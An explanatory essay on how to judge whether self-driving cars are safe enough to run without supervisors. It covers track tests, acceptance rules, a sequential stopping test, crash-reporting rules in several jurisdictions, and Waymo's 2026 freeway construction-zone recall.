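On a test track, a real car uses its own brakes and tyres, and usually its own sensors, so the tests can expose errors in the simulator. Suppose the simulator assumes that a car on a wet road can slow by 7 metres per second every second, but track tests show it slows by only 5. From 45 mph, the braking distance is then about 40 metres instead of 29. Every simulated stop from that speed with less than 11 metres to spare would really have been a crash.

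Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of FSD, now an old release, on the track at Michigan. Low robotic platforms, which the Tesla could drive over without damage, moved a dummy car and a dummy child into its path. The Tesla passed all five cases with a car turning left in front of it and all five with a child crossing the road. The researchers intended this only as a demonstration. If the cases were random draws, five passes out of five would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

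Track tests are too slow and expensive to estimate a low crash rate directly. According to Betschinske and colleagues, it is also difficult to control several moving vehicles precisely enough to repeat a complex scenario, and a track's surroundings are much simpler than a real street's. An assessor can learn more from a limited number of runs by repeating the same cases in the simulator and comparing when the car brakes and where it stops. The most informative cases are those where the simulated car barely avoids a crash, since a small error there changes the result.

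Augmented reality can add more traffic to a track test. At Michigan, a real Lincoln running Autoware drove around an otherwise empty track while its software received the positions of simulated vehicles. In one run, a simulated vehicle ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but still hit it. The simulated crash couldn't damage the real car, but this version of the test again bypassed the car's sensors.

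Weather is harder to arrange because testers can't choose the conditions on the day they use the track. Some use chambers that produce artificial rain, fog or spray around real sensors or vehicles. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that only three of 235 studies had used one.

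## Deciding to remove the supervisor or widen the operating envelope

A company that has estimated its system's crash rate in the target conditions still has to decide whether that rate is low enough. It should choose its acceptance rule before anyone sees the estimate. It also needs a way to find out quickly if the estimate was wrong, because the public will already be sharing the road with the cars.

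### Four acceptance rules

The simplest rule is that the system must crash less often than the average human driver. In the IIHS study, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. An assessor should use the upper end of Waymo's interval for this comparison, so that a short, lucky record isn't enough to pass. That upper end is 1.64, still well below the human rate. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a stricter version called positive risk balance, which compares injuries and deaths with those in a state-of-the-art car driven by a person.

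A second rule compares the system with a careful and competent driver instead of the average one. The European Union's approval rules refer to such a driver, but nobody knows that driver's crash rate. Op den Camp and de Gelder cite one attempt to define competent driving by having expert assessors rate drivers, but so far it covers only keeping a safe distance on highways. Waymo's upper limit of 1.64 is 40% of the average human rate, so Waymo passes this rule unless careful and competent drivers crash at least 60% less often than average.

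Under a third rule, the system must not make any group of road users worse off. Suppose human drivers have 3.8 crashes with other vehicles and 0.2 with pedestrians per million miles, while a self-driving system has 0.6 and 0.4. The total falls from 4 to 1 but crashes with pedestrians double, so the system passes the first rule and fails this one. This rule is hard to apply because each group has few crashes. The IIHS study, for example, included three Waymo crashes with cyclists. If an assessor checks 20 groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a system that harms none of them could have a 64% chance of failing at least once. The assessor should therefore choose a few groups in advance.

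Regulators use the fourth rule, the absence of unreasonable risk, the most, and it has no numerical threshold. A regulator can use it to act on a specific fault, such as failing to stop for school buses, even if the overall crash rate is excellent. But a company can't calculate in advance whether it will pass, and two regulators may disagree. This rule works better alongside a numerical one than in place of it.

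Op den Camp and de Gelder also describe a rule, known by the French acronym GAMAB, that a new system must be at least as good as the one it replaces. Under this rule, the benchmark for a new release of Waymo's software would be 1.28 instead of 4.06.

### Changing one thing at a time

In the earlier worked example, the supervised test record showed 0.249 crashes per million miles, and the forecast for driverless cars in the target conditions was 31.8. Suppose the company removes the supervisor and changes the conditions on the same day, then records 60 crashes per million miles. The supervisors may have been preventing 97% of crashes instead of 95%, or heavy rain at night may make up 19% of the miles instead of 10%, and the crash rate alone can't show which is right. In the first case the company needs better software everywhere, while in the second it might only need to suspend the service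 in heavy rain.

If the company had first removed the supervisor in the test conditions, it could have compared the result with the forecast of 4.98, and a large difference would have suggested that the supervisor's effect was the cause. It can also remove the supervisor in one condition at a time. If cars drive alone in ordinary conditions but keep a supervisor for heavy rain at night, the overall rate in the target mix is 0.90 × 2 + 0.10 × 15, or 3.3 crashes per million miles, about a tenth of the fully driverless rate. The company would need a good weather forecast, because a supervisor can't join a car mid-trip when heavy rain starts.

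A staged release applies the same idea to a whole service:

1. A monitor rides in every car. The company replays the interventions to forecast the machine-alone crash rate.
2. The company takes the monitors out of some cars, on the same streets and with the same software, and compares the two groups.
3. A small fleet runs with no monitors at all.
4. The company adds new streets, hours or weather, one at a time, with monitors again if the forecast for the new conditions is poor.

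The small fleet in the third stage limits the harm from a bad forecast. At 31.8 crashes per million miles, ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day would crash about once a month, while 1,000 cars would crash about three times a day. But ten cars would need almost three years to drive a million miles, so the company has to enlarge the fleet as confidence grows. A small fleet also doesn't test whether remote staff can handle a large one.

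*No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, a 2017 blog post, defends this kind of release against the argument that companies must first prove their cars safe. Society licenses teenagers after a very basic test, although they crash more than experienced drivers, and takes the licence away if they do badly. The post proposes treating driverless cars similarly, by tracking them carefully and bringing back safety drivers if they crash too often. The comparison has a weakness, which is a good reason to keep the early fleet small: unlike a bad teenage driver, a bad software release can be in every car of a fleet.

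### Waymo's order and Tesla's

Waymo removed the supervisor early, but in few conditions. In 2019 and 2020, its driverless cars stayed on slower roads around Phoenix and avoided heavy rain. They started using freeways years later. Removing the supervisor before adding conditions produces driverless miles that need no correction for a supervisor's effect, but the record in each new condition starts from almost nothing.

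Tesla has gathered miles in a much wider range of conditions, nearly all with an owner supervising. Its Austin robotaxis ran with monitors for about seven months before some began to run without them. The argument for widening the conditions first is that customers' cars meet rare conditions all over the country while somebody can intervene. But this order leaves more uncertainty about what will happen when the monitor is removed. The earlier estimates of the crash rate without a monitor, based on the monitored Austin record, ranged from about 4 to 39 police-reportable crashes per million miles. Tesla also changed the software and the mix of streets, rather than changing one thing at a time.

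Miles driven without a supervisor in the car are still supervised if someone watching from a following car, as in Tesla's reported practice in January, can intervene. The same is true if a remote employee watches one car continuously and can intervene. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle also isn't travelling autonomously if a person is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. An assessor who counts such miles as driverless will credit the self-driving system with avoiding crashes that the watcher prevented.

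### A test that can stop early

A company releasing cars in stages needs a rule for when to stop or continue. If it checks an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every crash, each check is another chance to be misled by luck. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows for continuous checking.

Suppose the company wants to know whether its driverless cars are as good as Waymo's, with 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, or only as good as human drivers, with 4.06. After *k* crashes in *n* million miles, the Poisson formula gives the probability of the record under each rate. Dividing the second probability by the first gives

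(4.06 / 1.28)ᵏ × e^(−(4.06 − 1.28)*n*)

The running score is the natural logarithm of this ratio:

score = 1.154 × crashes − 2.78 × million miles

Each crash raises the score by 1.154, and each crash-free million miles lowers it by 2.78. The company stops if the score reaches +2.94 and accepts the lower rate if it reaches −2.94. These limits are ±ln(0.95 / 0.05), which keeps the chance of each kind of error to about 5%. At either limit, the record is at least 19 times as probable under one rate as under the other.

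| Record so far | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 crashes in 100,000 miles | +3.18 | Stop |
| 3 crashes in 500,000 miles | +2.07 | Continue testing |
| No crashes in 1.06 million miles | −2.95 | Accept |
| 1 crash in 1.06 million miles | −1.79 | Continue testing |
| 2 crashes in 2 million miles | −3.25 | Accept |

Two crashes are never enough to stop the cars, however early they happen. Each crash adds about 415,000 miles to the distance needed for acceptance. On average, the test takes roughly 2 million miles to accept a car with the lower crash rate and 1.5 million to stop one with the higher crash rate. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would take about 3.6 million.

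The test can stop a relatively safe car if its crash rate falls between the two rates. It would stop a car with 2.4 crashes per million miles about half the time, although that car crashes 41% less often than people do. A company that would accept a rate of 2.4 should choose different rates before starting the test.

As in any other comparison, the result depends on how a crash is defined. Motorhead counted 24 driverless crash reports from Tesla's robotaxis in nearly 2 million miles. If two were police-reportable, the score would be −3.25, a pass, but if eight were, it would be +3.67, and Tesla would have to stop. The IIHS share of 22% gives about five police-reportable crashes and a score of +0.2, which is inconclusive. These scores also don't account for when each crash happened, and an early cluster could have ended the test sooner.

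### Why an update may restart the count

The test assumes that the crash rate stays the same, so a good record from old software can hide a fault in the new release. Suppose one release drives a million miles without a crash, for a score of −2.78, and the next has three crashes in its first 100,000 miles. If the company keeps a single score for both releases, the score is now +0.40 and the cars keep driving. Restarting from zero with the new release would give a score of +3.18, and the company would stop the cars.

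Restarting the mile count after an update delays a large fleet only briefly. Waymo's cars drive over 4 million miles a week, so they can cover 1.06 million in about two days. Tesla's driverless robotaxis would need about three months at their average pace between January and October 2026, and another update would probably arrive first. The 2017 post also argues that no single version will drive hundreds of millions of miles until fleets are huge, but that testing of the previous version still matters because most revisions are very similar to it.

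One compromise is to count the old record towards accepting a release if simulation and replays show similar driving, but to restart the stopping rule from zero for each release. The old record can then speed up approval without delaying an alarm.

Checking that a release is no worse than the one before takes longer. With the same error rates, a test to distinguish Waymo's rate of 1.28 from double that rate needs about 7 million miles on average to accept a good release. Waymo drives that far in less than two weeks, but Tesla's driverless fleet would take well over a year at its average pace.

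### What regulators require in late 2026

An assessor outside a company can apply these rules only with data on miles driven, broken down by driving condition and by the human's role. None of the main sets of rules guarantees both breakdowns.

In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has governed crash reports since 16 June 2025. A company must report an ADS crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash meets a severity threshold, which includes any death, hospital visit, airbag deployment or towed vehicle, any collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, and property damage likely to exceed $1,000. If the only harm is property damage below $1,000, the company has to report the crash only if its car was the sole vehicle involved or struck something. A crash in which another driver hits the back of a waiting robotaxi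 and does $500 of damage is therefore no longer counted, so totals from before and after June 2025 aren't directly comparable.

For driver-assistance systems, the order does not require companies to report a crash solely because a vehicle was towed or there was ordinary property damage. If a company relabelled a driver-assistance system as an ADS, its reported crashes could rise even if the cars drove as before. NHTSA acknowledges that companies sometimes confused the two categories under earlier versions of the order.

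The order doesn't require companies to report mileage, and IIHS complains that most don't disclose it, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was inside its operating envelope, and the written description of the crash. An assessor would need these items to sort crashes by software version and driving conditions. The reports have a field for who was driving, but Motorhead found that Tesla hadn't marked some remote drivers there.

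California collects separate mileage totals for supervised and driverless tests. But California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires causes such as weather or construction to be reported only for system failures, and it doesn't require mileage to be broken down by condition. An assessor can therefore count failures in rain but can't calculate the number of failures per mile driven in rain.

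Once a company has permission to run a service, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires it to report each car's miles every quarter, but again not the conditions they were driven in. The DMV approves a service if the company's testing convinces it that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The changes listed as needing new approval don't include a new software release. They are changes to the automation level, road type, area or hours, raising the top speed by more than 15 mph, and lifting a restriction such as one on bad weather.

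To widen the envelope of an ordinary car, the company must also drive at least 25,000 test miles throughout the new envelope, with or without a safety driver. That distance provides almost no evidence about the crash rate, because even if the cars have no crashes, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 120 crashes per million miles. The driverless car in the worked example, with 31.8 crashes per million miles, would have a 45% chance of finishing without a crash, or 96% with its supervisor. The DMV therefore has to rely on the company's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. If problems appear later, the DMV can shrink the fleet or the envelope, or require a test driver in the car again.

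The United Nations adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation uses a safety case and the test of unreasonable risk, and it requires manufacturers to monitor and report on their vehicles in service. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports that a co-chair of the drafting group said the drafts relied more on these than on strict pass/fail tests. This approach suits systems that change often, but outsiders will learn how many miles the vehicles have driven in each condition only if manufacturers count those miles and authorities publish the counts.

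The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to the second acceptance rule. It requires the government to write safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised feature operates either with a "user-in-charge", who may have to take over when the system signals them to, or without one. The government must monitor how the vehicles perform and publish annual reports, but the Act itself doesn't require reporting of miles driven in each condition. In 2025, ministers planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

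| Rules | Miles by condition | Human's role |
|---|---|---|
| US federal order | No mileage at all | For crashes only |
| California, testing | No, only miles per car | Yes, separate miles with and without a driver |
| California, deployment | No, only miles per car | Only through the automation level in the permit |
| UN regulation | Depends on in-service reports | Depends on in-service reports |
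| UK Act | Not required by the Act itself | Specified for each authorised feature |

### Waymo's freeway pause

The IIHS data contain no driverless freeway miles, so Waymo's good record on city streets was little help in predicting how its cars would handle freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which includes Waymo's chronology, lists 13 events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars and staff responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Some failed to recognise the zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards.

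Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, pausing it in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, according to Tolomia (2026) in *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*. FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reported that service on surface streets continued. The 2017 post had recommended this kind of response, since withdrawing from the dangerous condition leaves most customers with a service. It doesn't remove all the risk of the freeway trips, because some of them move to city streets, which have their own crash rate.

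The recall report mentions no collision in any of the 13 events. In a sequential test that counted only crashes, every mile driven in those weeks would have lowered the score and counted as evidence of safety. A company therefore also needs limits on dangerous events that haven't yet caused a crash, such as entering a closed lane at speed.

Waymo told SFist (2026) that its cars safely pass construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. That is about 380,000 passes over the 38 days from the first event to the last, or one listed event per 29,000 passes. But the total presumably includes zones on city streets, where the cars do most of their driving. If only 1% of the passes were on freeways, the rate there would be about one in 290. The events also clustered, with five on one day and seven on another, so a margin of error that assumed they were independent would be too narrow.

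On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, and on 16 June it began updating their software. The update recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Freeway service began to return on 25 June. The recall report gives no test results for the fix. By the 3/*n* rule, Waymo would need 30,000 encounters with freeway construction zones, with no wrongful entries, to show with 95% confidence that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one in 10,000.

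Waymo also made more remote assistance available to cars that enter a freeway construction zone. Adding human help while fixing the software was sensible for passengers, but it means a good freeway record since June isn't enough to tell how much of the improvement came from the software.
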